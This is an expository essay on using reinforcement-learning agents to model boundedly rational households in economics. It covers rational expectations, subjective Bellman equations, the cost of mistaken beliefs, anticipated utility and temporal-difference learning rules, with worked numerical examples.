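# Modelling bounded rationality with reinforcement-learning agents that learn values from experience

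## Rational expectations, bounded rationality and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. Economists have begun to use it to model people who do not know how their world works. For example, a household deciding how much of this year's income to save should save more if its earner is likely to lose their job, but it does not know how likely that is. Most economic models assume that it knows the true probability. In a model built on reinforcement learning, the household may misjudge the value of saving because it learns only from its own years in and out of work and how it fared with a lot or a little in the bank.

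The amount the household should save depends heavily on its risk of losing the job. Suppose it earns 100 this year, and next year will earn 100 if it keeps the job and 40 if it loses it. It cares about the two years equally, savings earn no interest, and its satisfaction each year is the logarithm of what it spends, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the risk of losing the job is 2 per cent, it does best to save about 1.4. If the risk is 10 per cent, it does best to save about 6.1. A household that believes the risk is 2 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent therefore saves less than a quarter of what it should. It may be slow to learn this from experience, because even at a true risk of 10 per cent a year, about six workers in ten keep their jobs for five years running.

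### The household's problem in symbols

Economists and computer scientists write problems of this kind as a Markov decision process, which has five parts.

- The states $s$ are the situations the household can be in, here the cash it holds and whether it has a job.
- The actions $a$ are its choices, here how much of the cash to spend.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is what it gets at once, here the satisfaction from spending.
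- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are the true chances of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action.
- The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one period away.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a modeller can include the last few periods in the state, as Abel (2019) points out in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a household of this kind from a model by Kaplowitz (2025). The household's cash is its current income plus past savings with interest, and it chooses what share to spend without knowing the probabilities of moving between work and unemployment.

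A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "spend 90 per cent of the cash when employed and 70 per cent when unemployed". Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, whose discounted sum is $r_t + \beta r_{t+1} + \beta^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\beta = 0.96$, a reward ten years away counts for about two thirds as much as the same reward today.

The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of that number when the household starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same average when the household first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both obey the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, by which a value equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of what comes next:

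$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$$

For the best possible policy, the household picks the action with the highest value in every state:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

Anyone who knows $r$ and $P$ can solve this by dynamic programming. One starts with any guess for $V^{*}$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

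A few cases have an exact answer. Shi (2022), in *Learning from zero*, works with one of them, a consumer who owns capital $k$ and produces $zk^{\alpha}$, where $z$ is productivity and varies at random. The consumer eats part of the output and keeps the rest as next period's capital $k'$, the old capital having worn out. With logarithmic satisfaction the equation is

$$v(k,z) = \max_{k'}\big[\log(zk^{\alpha}-k') + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,v(k',z')\big]$$

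where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the true probabilities. Guess that $v$ has the form $A + B\log k + D\log z$. The best $k'$ is then the share $\beta B/(1+\beta B)$ of output. Matching the terms in $\log k$ on the two sides gives $B = \alpha/(1-\alpha\beta)$, so the consumer always saves the share $\alpha\beta$.

That is a convenient benchmark, but future productivity enters only as a separate term that saving cannot affect. A consumer who planned correctly from false beliefs about productivity would therefore still save the share $\alpha\beta$. This makes Shi's economy well suited to testing whether a learner comes to plan well, but poorly suited to measuring the harm that false beliefs about risk can do. For the household facing job loss, such beliefs can change how much it saves.

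### What rational expectations assumes

Rational expectations is the assumption that the household's subjective probabilities are the $P$ of the true model. John Muth proposed it in 1961 as the hypothesis that firms' subjective probabilities cluster around the objective ones that the theory implies. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) describes the hypothesis and its early history.

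Muth's example was a market in which producers must commit themselves one period ahead. Measure price and quantity as deviations from their long-run averages. Demand is $-bp_t$. Supply is $cp^{e}_t + u_t$, where $p^{e}_t$ is the price that producers expected and $u_t$ is a shock such as the weather. Setting the two equal gives

$$p_t = -\frac{c}{b}\,p^{e}_t - \frac{1}{b}\,u_t$$

so a high expected price calls forth a large supply and brings the actual price down. Suppose producers simply expect last period's price. Then a high price this year means, on average, a low one next year, and producers get the direction wrong every time. Under rational expectations $p^{e}_t$ must equal the average price that the equation itself generates, which works out as $-\mathbb{E}[u_t]/(b+c)$. If the weather is unpredictable and averages zero, producers expect the average price. They are still wrong in most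 years, but in no way that they could have foreseen.

In 1971, Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott explicitly criticised the older approach, in which forecasts are a fixed function of past prices. They wrote, in a passage that Moll quotes, that the resulting errors are "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible".

The flaw is worse when a government can exploit it. Suppose people raise their inflation forecast each year by half of the latest error, and the central bank raises inflation by one percentage point every year. The forecast settles two points below actual inflation, even though anyone could infer the policy from the published figures. In a model where employment rises when inflation exceeds expectations, the bank could keep employment higher indefinitely. With rational expectations, people anticipate the extra point, and only unpredictable shocks surprise them.

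Lucas used rational expectations in a model of money and output in 1972, and Thomas Sargent was among those who made the idea standard in macroeconomics. It appealed partly because the model itself determined expectations, so economists no longer had to measure them or make them up. Looking back in 1996, Sargent credited its success partly to the fact that it stopped modellers from setting people's expectations at will and added no new parameters. Anyone who gives up rational expectations needs another way to constrain what people in the model expect.

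The drawback of the rational expectations hypothesis is how much people in the model have to know. This objection is older than the hypothesis itself. In 1935 Oskar Morgenstern attacked its predecessor, perfect foresight, for the "improbably high demands placed on the intellectual capacity of economic agents".

### Simon's procedure and Sargent's econometrician

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality to cover "the whole range of limitations on human knowledge and human computation" (quoted in Shi) that keep people from behaving as economic theory predicts. His examples were that people lack a complete and consistent ranking of all possible choices, think of only a small fraction of the alternatives, and cannot foresee the consequences.

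Simon also wanted economists to study how people reach a choice, whereas standard theory studies the outcome. Two households may save the same 10 per cent, one after careful calculation and the other because a neighbour does. A theory of outcomes treats them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them as soon as circumstances change. Similarly, every chess position has a best move, but no player can search the whole tree of possible games to find it, so its existence explains little about how anyone plays.

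Sargent's 1993 programme came from within the rational-expectations school. People in a rational-expectations model already know the economy's parameters, while an econometrician has to estimate them from data. Sargent proposed modelling people as econometricians who revise their forecasts as data arrive, an approach now known as adaptive learning. In Shi's account, these agents reach a rational-expectations equilibrium in the limit, and Sargent was interested in how the economy behaves before then. The approach does not explain why a household would run one regression rather than another, which is one of Shi's reasons for seeking an alternative.

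### Learning to act without the probabilities

Reinforcement learning uses the same decision process, but the agent does not know the transition probabilities or, in the usual formulation, the reward function. It observes its state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. From this experience it has to estimate values well enough to act on them.

Reinforcement learning grew out of two lines of research, the psychology of animal learning and optimal control. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger, 2020) traces the first to Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1911, in which cats shut in a box pressed levers and pulled cords until the door opened, and over time repeated what had worked. Optimal control, the engineering problem for which Bellman devised his equation, mostly involved no learning. The two lines came together in the late 1980s.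 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Atashbar and Shi, 2022) identifies the Q-learning algorithm of 1989, which estimates action values from experience alone, as the first modern method.

Thorndike's cats faced two difficulties that a saver also faces. First, when several actions come before a reward, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. Second, an animal that repeats the first action that worked never finds out whether another works better. Learners therefore need exploration, the occasional choice of an action that does not currently look best.

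### From algorithm to model of a person

Abel's philosophy thesis gives the general argument for treating reinforcement learning as a theory of bounded rationality. Any physical agent has limited time and memory and sees the world only from its own position, so it must choose which evidence to collect. Abel's example is a search for a pink toy elephant among several boxes, where each look takes time and what turns up in one box changes where it makes sense to look next. Statistical theories that treat data as given omit this choice, as do theories of rational choice that assume the agent knows the consequences of its actions. A reinforcement-learning agent has to discover both what is feasible and what is desirable while its decisions are already affecting it. A modeller can then add limits one at a time, on computing steps per decision, memory or initial knowledge, and measure how much less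 reward the agent gets than one that knew everything from the start.

This argument is about how to state the problem, and it would hold even if no human learned this way. For evidence that people do, Abel and Shi both turn to neuroscience. Shi cites work linking short bursts of the brain chemical dopamine to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, a quantity central to many of these algorithms. The link makes the mechanism plausible, but it falls far short of explaining how a family saves over decades.

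Shi applied the idea to macroeconomics by placing a learning agent in the growth economy described above. The agent knows neither how productivity moves nor how much it likes consumption, and learns both by consuming and observing the results. One neural network chooses its actions and another estimates their value. Its Bellman equation uses subjective expectations, based on its own evolving beliefs instead of the true probabilities.

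Shi describes the exercise as building on both Simon and Sargent. It avoids the dispute over which learning rule to assume less fully than Shi claims. Although the modeller no longer picks a regression, they still pick the networks, the learning rate and the amount of exploration, all of which affect behaviour. The learner fully has only one of Simon's three limitations, the inability to foresee consequences. The modeller gives it the full set of actions, and its reward function ranks every outcome consistently, although the learner has to discover that ranking.

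Moll came to reinforcement learning from a different problem. Wages and interest rates depend on the whole distribution of wealth in models where households differ in wealth. A household with rational expectations that wants to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage must therefore forecast that entire distribution. The distribution becomes part of the state in the household's Bellman equation, making the equation so large that the best numerical methods struggle with it. Moll argues that households can't plausibly be solving an equation that specialists with powerful computers can barely solve. Moll proposes modelling people as forecasting prices directly, and sets three criteria for any theory of how they do so: it should be easy to compute, agree with the evidence on expectations, and let beliefs respond to policy changes, to address the Lucas critique.

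Moll lists reinforcement learning as one of several candidates, alongside the regressions of adaptive learning, and calls the case for their promise speculative. Moll's approach is also a narrower departure than Shi's, because it gives up rational expectations about prices but keeps households that optimise and markets that clear, while Shi's learner does not even know its own tastes. Modellers choose how much the modelled person doesn't know, and they need to justify that choice in each case.

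### Solving a model and describing a person

Most economists who use reinforcement learning accept rational expectations. They use it to find the rational solution when a model has too many states for dynamic programming. In their 2022 survey of the macroeconomic work, Atashbar and Shi place the larger group of papers in this category. One of these papers trains an artificial central bank to find the interest-rate rule that best meets its targets for inflation and output, but it isn't meant to describe how real central bankers behave. The smaller group treats households as boundedly rational and studies how they behave while they learn. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the smaller group because it proposes the method as a general approach to bounded rationality.

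Rawat observes that the two uses share the same code and differ in what the analyst claims about the output. Results from one algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, illustrate why that claim matters. Atashbar and Shi (2023), in *AI and Macroeconomic Modeling*, applied it to a standard business-cycle model and reported that the agent's choices came close to the optimal ones, though learning was unstable in some runs. Rawat compared it with dynamic programming on a similar model. Dynamic programming achieved an average return of 45.86 in 14 seconds, while the learning algorithm achieved 45.17 in nearly ten minutes. For someone solving the model, the lower return is an error, and the learning algorithm is the wrong tool for a problem this small.

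Shi's learner descends from the same algorithm, but Shi is studying the difference. Shi states a different purpose from that of the algorithm's designers and an interest in agents who never stop exploring. Rawat reports that Shi's agent recovers the optimal saving rule in the long run, but Shi is more cautious in the introduction, writing that the agent may never learn to decide optimally, mainly because it keeps exploring.

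The descriptive use also changes what counts as a good result. Someone who only wants to solve a model can train the algorithm for as long as the computer allows, and the steps along the way don't represent anything. If the algorithm represents a person, each training step is a period of that person's life, and its mistakes along the way should resemble people's mistakes. Rawat's runs took 60,000 steps each, which is far longer than a household's lifetime if each step is a year. Kaplowitz's household, which starts with the rational solution and then learns from experience, lives for fifty quarters.

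## Writing the Bellman equation with the agent's own expectations

A household that does not know its chance of losing its job cannot use the Bellman equation in its usual form, because the average on the right-hand side requires the true transition probabilities. Shi keeps the equation and changes the average:

$$Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[Q^{\mu}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big], \qquad a_{t+1}=\mu(s_{t+1})$$

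The reward, discount factor and action value are as before, and $\mu$ is the policy. In Shi's economy, the state $s_t$ is the goods the agent has available in period $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the share it consumes. The new symbol $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the subjective expectation, an average over what the agent itself expects to come next. This expectation changes as the agent gains experience.

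Because the agent's belief changes, the Bellman equation needs a time index. Each period's belief gives its own version of the equation. It is easiest to hold the belief fixed first and let it change later.

### One belief, one set of values

Suppose the agent holds fixed subjective probabilities $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$, right or wrong, and we put two different guesses at the state values through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For any given action, the rewards are the same, so the results differ only by $\beta$ times an average of the gaps between the guesses, which is at most $\beta$ times the largest gap. Choosing the best action in each state does not raise this bound, so every pass shrinks the largest gap by at least the factor $\beta$. If the equation had two different solutions, a pass would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible,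 so there is at most one solution.

This is a standard theorem for bounded rewards, and *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) includes a version of it. The proof does not require $\hat P$ to be true, so a household with absurd beliefs about the labour market still has well-defined values and can plan from them without making logical errors. Economists call this internal rationality.

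### Safe and Risky

A small example shows how a wrong belief leads to a wrong choice. An agent is in one of two states, Good or Bad. In Good, it can choose Safe or Risky. Safe gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in Good. Risky gives a reward of 1.5 but has a true probability of 0.2 of moving the agent to Bad. In Bad, the agent receives 0, has no choice of action, and returns to Good with probability 0.5 each period. The discount factor is 0.9.

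An agent that always plays Safe gets 1 for ever, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. For an agent that always plays Risky, write $G$ and $B$ for the values of the two states and $p$ for the chance of falling:

$$G = 1.5 + 0.9\,[(1-p)G + pB], \qquad B = 0.9\,[0.5G + 0.5B]$$

The second equation gives $B = \tfrac{9}{11}G$. Substituting it into the first gives

$$G = \frac{1.5}{0.1 + 0.1636\,p}$$

At the true chance of 0.2 this is 11.30, so Risky is the better policy. It remains better until $p$ reaches about 0.306, where the two policies are equally good.

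The agent has to estimate $p$. Suppose it has tried Risky five times and fallen twice. It estimates $p$ at 0.4, values always playing Risky at 9.07, and so plays Safe. If the true chance is 0.2, about 26 per cent of agents fall at least twice in five tries. The agent's mistaken belief is self-confirming, because playing Safe produces no evidence about Risky that could correct it.

More evidence might not help even if the agent got it. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines a subjective Markov decision process as an ordinary one together with a family of transition probabilities that the agent considers possible. The process is misspecified if the true probabilities are outside that family. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses the same construction. If the agent in the example thinks that the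 chance of falling must be either 0.35 or 0.7, a thousand tries of Risky will convince it that the chance is 0.35, and it will play Safe.

### How much a wrong probability costs

The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in value by the error in the probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out the usual proof. Fix a policy, let $V$ be its value under the true probabilities $P$ and $\hat V$ its value under the believed ones, and subtract one Bellman equation from the other. The rewards cancel, leaving

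$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \beta\,\varepsilon(s) + \beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

$$\varepsilon(s)=\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\big]\hat V(s')$$

The term $\varepsilon(s)$ is the mistake the agent makes by looking one step ahead with the wrong probabilities. The last term accounts for the same kind of mistake in later periods. The total error is therefore $\beta$ times the discounted sum of the one-step mistakes in the states the agent actually visits.

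The agent that believes the chance of falling is 0.4 values Good at 9.07 and Bad at 7.42 when it always plays Risky. Its belief is 0.2 too high, and the two values differ by 1.65, so each visit to Good adds a one-step error of $0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.33$. Discounted visits to Good total 7.53, so the full error is $0.9 \times 0.33 \times 7.53$, or about 2.24. Before rounding, this equals the difference between 11.30 and 9.07.

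To get a general bound, let $d$ be the largest error the agent makes in the probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. No value can then exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\beta)$, so no one-step mistake can exceed $d$ times that, and

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)| \le \frac{\beta\, d\, R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

In the example the bound is 27, which is useless because no policy there could be worth more than 15. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a better bound, which cannot be tightened further and grows less than proportionally with $d$. One way to see why such an improvement is possible is to run the true and imagined worlds side by side. They can be made to agree with probability at least $1-d$ at each step, and they can diverge only once. Counting only that divergence gives a bound of 9.6 here.

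That is still four times the actual error, because a bound that covers every problem has to allow for the worst one. A modeller who knows the problem can get a tighter bound by replacing $R_{\max}/(1-\beta)$ with the gap in value between the best and worst next states. With the believed gap of 1.65, the bound falls to 2.97. Likewise, a mistaken belief about job loss distorts a household's values in proportion to how much worse off it expects to be without the job, so the same mistake distorts them less where unemployment benefits are generous.

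An error in value matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) shows that the loss from acting on a wrong model is at most twice the largest error in value. The agent can undervalue the best policy by at most that error and overvalue the policy it picks by at most the same amount, and it picks a policy only if that policy looks at least as good as the best one. Here the agent undervalues Risky by 2.24 and values Safe correctly, so it can lose at most 2.24. It actually loses 1.30. The loss jumps from zero to the full 1.30 when the agent's belief rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

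### Is a learned value a belief?

So far the agent has calculated values from probabilities, which Shi's learner does not have. Its critic is a network that takes a state and an action and estimates their value. Training moves this estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the one state that happened to follow. Shi nevertheless calls the critic the agent's subjective belief. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, goes further and suggests viewing the networks' parameters as including the probabilities in the agent's subjective expectations.

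One can check whether any probabilities could lie behind a given value. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$\frac{Q(s,a)-r(s,a)}{\beta} = \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the state values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Suitable weights on those two values can give any number in that range. A value is therefore consistent with some transition belief exactly when the left-hand side, the implied continuation, falls in the range. Since an agent can hold a separate belief for each action in each state, a whole table of values is consistent with some set of beliefs if every entry meets this condition.

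Suppose an agent values Good at 10, because it plays Safe, and Bad at 8.18. Any value for Risky between 8.86 and 10.5 is then consistent with some belief about where Risky leads. A value of 9.85 corresponds to a believed chance of 0.4 of falling to Bad. But a learned value of 1.05 implies a continuation value of $(1.05-1.5)/0.9 = -0.5$, which no such belief can produce.

Learning from experience easily produces values like this. Suppose the agent's estimate for Risky starts at zero, and it tries Risky once without falling. The reward plus the discounted value of Good is $1.5 + 0.9\times 10 = 10.5$. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way there gives 1.05. After one successful trial, the agent values Risky far less than it would if it were certain of falling every time.

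The test becomes stricter when the agent knows part of how its world works. A household may know that its savings will still be in the bank next year and be unsure only whether it will have a job. The implied continuation must then lie between the value of those savings with a job and their value without one. Kaplowitz's household, as Rawat describes it, knows its own satisfaction from spending and learns the continuation directly, as a function of its employment and savings. It never estimates the chance of losing its job, but it behaves as if it had such an estimate exactly when the learned continuation stays within that narrow range.

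Even if an agent passes the test, several different beliefs may fit its values. A belief over $n$ states has $n-1$ free numbers, and the value determines only one of them, so it implies a single belief only when there are two states. With three states worth 10, 9 and 8, a continuation value of 9 fits an agent that is certain of the middle state, one that expects the best or the worst with equal chance, and one that gives each state a probability of one third. The three agents make the same choices today, but if a new policy makes the worst state less bad, the agent that expects that state half the time should revise its plans, while the agent that is certain of the middle state should not.

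The natural reply is that the value is a belief about returns, not about transitions. People do hold such beliefs. Someone can think that evening classes aren't worth the trouble without having any view on their chance of passing the exam or how the certificate would affect their pay. Shi's definitions also suggest this reading, since the critic approximates a belief about the returns to an action in a state. I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but accepting it means giving up more than it seems to.

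Researchers can survey households about how likely they are to lose their jobs, but a learner that holds only beliefs about returns has no such probability to compare with their answers. It also cannot predict how a change in benefits would affect it, and can learn this only by experiencing the change. The value 1.05 is better described as an unfinished estimate than as a belief about returns. Risky gives an immediate reward of 1.5 and no later reward is negative, so an agent that remembered its own experience could not expect a total below 1.5.

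Shi's language fits better once the estimate is finished. Shi's learner stores its experiences in a memory and trains the critic to minimise the average squared error over samples from it. If the network could fit every state and action separately, and training ran until the values settled, each value would equal the reward plus the discounted average value of the next states in memory. That is the Bellman equation with remembered frequencies as the probabilities. An agent that remembered falling in two of five tries of Risky would value Risky at 9.85, the same as if it believed the probability of falling was 0.4. However, Shi's networks start from random values, and the behaviour of interest occurs before they settle.

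### Planning with an estimate that will change

A learner's beliefs move, and a sufficiently thoughtful learner would take that into account. Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, compare three agents facing a Markov decision process:

- The rational-expectations agent knows the transition probabilities.
- The Bayesian planner does not know them. It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and, when it chooses, allows for what it will learn later.
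- The anticipated-utility agent revises its beliefs by the same rule, but at each date it plans as if today's estimate were final.

David Kreps proposed the anticipated-utility model in a lecture, *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1997). The difference between it and the Bayesian planner is easiest to see in the Bellman equations that Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, write for a central bank. The bank has two models of the economy. In one, higher inflation buys lower unemployment, and in the other, predictable inflation has no effect on unemployment. The bank puts probability $\alpha$ on the first, and Bayes' rule turns $\alpha$ into $B(\alpha,s')$ once the bank has seen the next state. If the bank is a Bayesian planner, its values satisfy

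$$V(s,\alpha)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\beta\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_1V\big(s',B(\alpha,s')\big)+\beta(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_2V\big(s',B(\alpha,s')\big)\Big\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages under the two models. If it is an anticipated-utility agent, they satisfy

$$\tilde W(s;\alpha)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\beta\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_1\tilde W(s';\alpha)+\beta(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_2\tilde W(s';\alpha)\Big\}$$

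The only change is that $\alpha$ stays fixed on the right-hand side. The bank "pretends that he cannot or will not learn", as Cogley and colleagues put it, and then learns anyway. This is inconsistent because each plan relies on future decisions that the agent will not make, since its beliefs will have changed by then. $\tilde W$ is therefore not the value that the agent should expect from its own behaviour.

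The anticipated-utility agent therefore sees no point in experimenting. In the Good and Bad example, suppose the agent thinks the chance of falling is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.4, so the agent keeps playing Safe. A Bayesian planner with the same belief can consider a plan such as "play Risky until the first fall, then Safe for ever". That plan is worth 10.62 if the chance is 0.2 and 9.12 if it is 0.7, or 10.02 on average. This is more than Safe is worth, so the planner tries Risky.

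The other consequence does not involve experiments. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) models a Bayesian household that is unsure how long expansions and recessions last. The household thinks an expansion continues from one month to the next with a probability of either 0.9855, as estimated from American data since 1947, or 0.8. Its actions do not affect which is true. If the two are given equal weight during an expansion, a Bayesian planner puts the chance of the expansion lasting another year at 45 per cent, because each further month of expansion would make the higher probability more likely to be the true one. An anticipated-utility household averages the two monthly probabilities and compounds the result, which gives 26 per cent.

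This hardly matters for the central bank. The Bayesian planner can always copy the other agent's choices, so it never does worse, and the difference between them measures the value of deliberate experiments. In the version fitted to American data, that difference was at most about 0.000025, on values that ran from roughly −0.035 to −0.005. The published version, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007), attributes this to random shocks, which move the economy enough for the bank to learn without experimenting. The agent that plays Safe can't learn this way, because the evidence it needs comes only from an action it avoids. A saver is closer to the central bank, since it finds out about job loss however much it spends.

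Cogley and Sargent also found that, in several examples of households smoothing their spending, anticipated utility came closer to the exact Bayesian choices than rational expectations did. Rational expectations, which assumes that the household knows the probabilities, also misrepresented the market price of risk, the extra return that people require for bearing risk.

Ma and Zhang show that a Bayesian household can behave very differently from one that knows the probabilities. In the first period, their Bayesian household consumed 12.4 per cent less than the informed household under one starting belief and 17.2 per cent less under another, because it feared that the expansion would soon end. It later consumed more than the informed household because it had built up wealth. The size of these effects depends heavily on the calibration, in which the lasting part of income falls by 99 per cent,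 from 1.85 in an expansion to 0.02 in a recession, far more than most households lose.

The Bayesian planner's drawback as a model of bounded rationality is that it knows less than the rational-expectations agent but has to compute more, because its beliefs become part of the state. With three candidate sets of probabilities and a belief grid in steps of 0.05, Ma and Zhang's method needs 231 belief points for every combination of wealth and economic conditions. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that efficient algorithms exist for a decision process with known probabilities, but not for finding the exact optimum when the probabilities are unknown. The anticipated-utility agent avoids this harder problem by repeatedly solving an easier one.

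Shi's learner resembles the anticipated-utility agent but does not use Bayes' rule. It values the next state with its current critic, although that critic will soon change. It also assumes that it will follow its policy exactly from the next period on, although it will keep adding random exploration to its actions. This exploration partly makes up for the learner's lack of a motive to experiment, but it is random, whereas the Bayesian planner experiments where the information is worth the utility it gives up.

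### When the agent does not know its own tastes

The subjective recursion is written as if the agent knew $r(s,a)$, but Shi's agent has to learn its tastes too. Strictly, the equation should contain an estimate $\hat r(s,a)$ as well as a subjective expectation. If the estimate is never off by more than $e$, using it adds at most $e/(1-\beta)$ to the error in value, or $10e$ in the example.

A mistake about tastes can have the same effect as a mistake about the world. An agent that knows the true chance of falling but thinks the reward for Risky is 1.3 will play Safe, because at that chance the reward has to be at least 1.33 for Risky to be worthwhile. The values alone do not show which mistake an agent is making. A value of 9.85 for Risky is equally consistent with an agent that knows the reward but believes the chance of falling is 0.4 and with one that knows the chance but believes the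 reward is 1.17.

Unknown rewards also weaken the test of whether a value is a belief, since a strange enough $\hat r$ can justify any value. To justify a value of 1.05, the agent would have to believe that Risky pays −6.3 or less, which is implausible because it has just been paid 1.5.

Whether the assumption is realistic depends on the choice. People often do not know how they will like retirement or a new city, but they have a much better idea of what it is like to spend a little less on groceries, which is closer to what Shi's agent has to discover. The agent's task is easier than a person's in another way, because it receives an exact number after every choice, while real rewards, as Shi acknowledges, are often unclear. A modeller can also have the agent learn about its future while knowing its tastes from the start, as Kaplowitz's household does.

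### Savage's subjective probabilities

Economists had a theory of personal probabilities long before they took up reinforcement learning. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. Both the probabilities and the utilities are subjective. Ortega and colleagues call this the standard theory of rationality in reinforcement learning too, and $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ looks like an application of it.

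The resemblance is closest for an agent that has a $\hat P$ and plans with it. Savage's theory derives probabilities from preferences over every conceivable bet. The agent that believes Risky leads to a fall with probability 0.4 should give up as much as 0.4 units of reward for a side bet that yields 1 unit if Risky leads to a fall. Shi's learner has values only for the actions in its problem, so it would have to take the bet many times to learn what the bet was worth. The amount it ended up willing to give up might not match its value for Risky, because nothing in the learning algorithm enforces the consistency that Savage's axioms require.

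On the other hand, Savage's axioms place almost no limits on what a person believes, so someone may satisfy all of them and still be delusional. In *Rationality of Belief*, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler give the example of a student who is certain of being a supremely gifted economist. After failing the preliminary exams, the student applies Bayes' rule correctly and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognize this gift.

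A modeller who gives up rational expectations needs another account of where beliefs come from, and reinforcement learning provides one. The agent learns its values from the rewards it has received, but they also depend on its starting values, which the modeller chooses. Suppose Safe starts at 10, Risky starts at 5, and the agent always takes the action it values more. As long as its value for Safe stays above 5, it will never try Risky, and its value for Risky will remain the one the modeller chose.

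## Choosing how experience changes the values

Once an agent does try Risky, the modeller has to decide how far one result should move its value. Nearly all the available rules share a form that Moll takes from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \eta\,(\text{target} - \text{old estimate})$$

The target is the value that the latest experience suggests. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to that experience. Any choice of target and learning rate assumes something about what a person remembers, even when the modeller makes it for convenience.

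### Temporal-difference learning, Sarsa and Q-learning

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the average in the Bellman equation, but each period gives it one draw: the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton proposed in 1988, uses that draw as the target:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \beta V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

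State values alone do not tell the agent what to do, because it does not know which action leads to which state. It therefore applies the same rule to action values, and needs a value for whatever it will do next. Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best, whether or not the agent takes it:

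$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \beta Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \beta \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Rawat illustrates the difference with a walker whose shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff and who occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning values each position as if the walker will take no more random steps, so it finds the route along the edge, and the walker sometimes falls off. Sarsa finds a safer route further from the edge. Similarly, a household that sometimes overspends by accident would come to value a larger reserve under Sarsa than under Q-learning. Sarsa suits a modeller who thinks people allow for their own lapses.

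All three rules look only one period ahead, so a late reward is slow to affect the values of earlier states. Rawat simulated a walk through 20 states with a single reward at the end. The one-step rule still had an average error of 0.40 after 200 walks. A learner that waited until the end and used the whole discounted reward as its target got the error below 0.05 after 52 walks. Intermediate versions keep a fading trace of recently visited states and use each prediction error to update the values of all of them. Slow learning matters for retirement saving, where the reward comes decades after the choice and a person goes through the process only once.

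### The learning rate as a theory of memory

Suppose the learning rate is $1/t$ for the $t$-th experience. The first target replaces the starting value entirely, the second gets half the weight, the third a third, and the estimate is always the plain average of the targets so far. With a constant rate, substituting the rule into itself gives

$$\text{estimate}_t = \eta x_t + \eta(1-\eta)x_{t-1} + \eta(1-\eta)^2 x_{t-2} + \dots + (1-\eta)^t x_0$$

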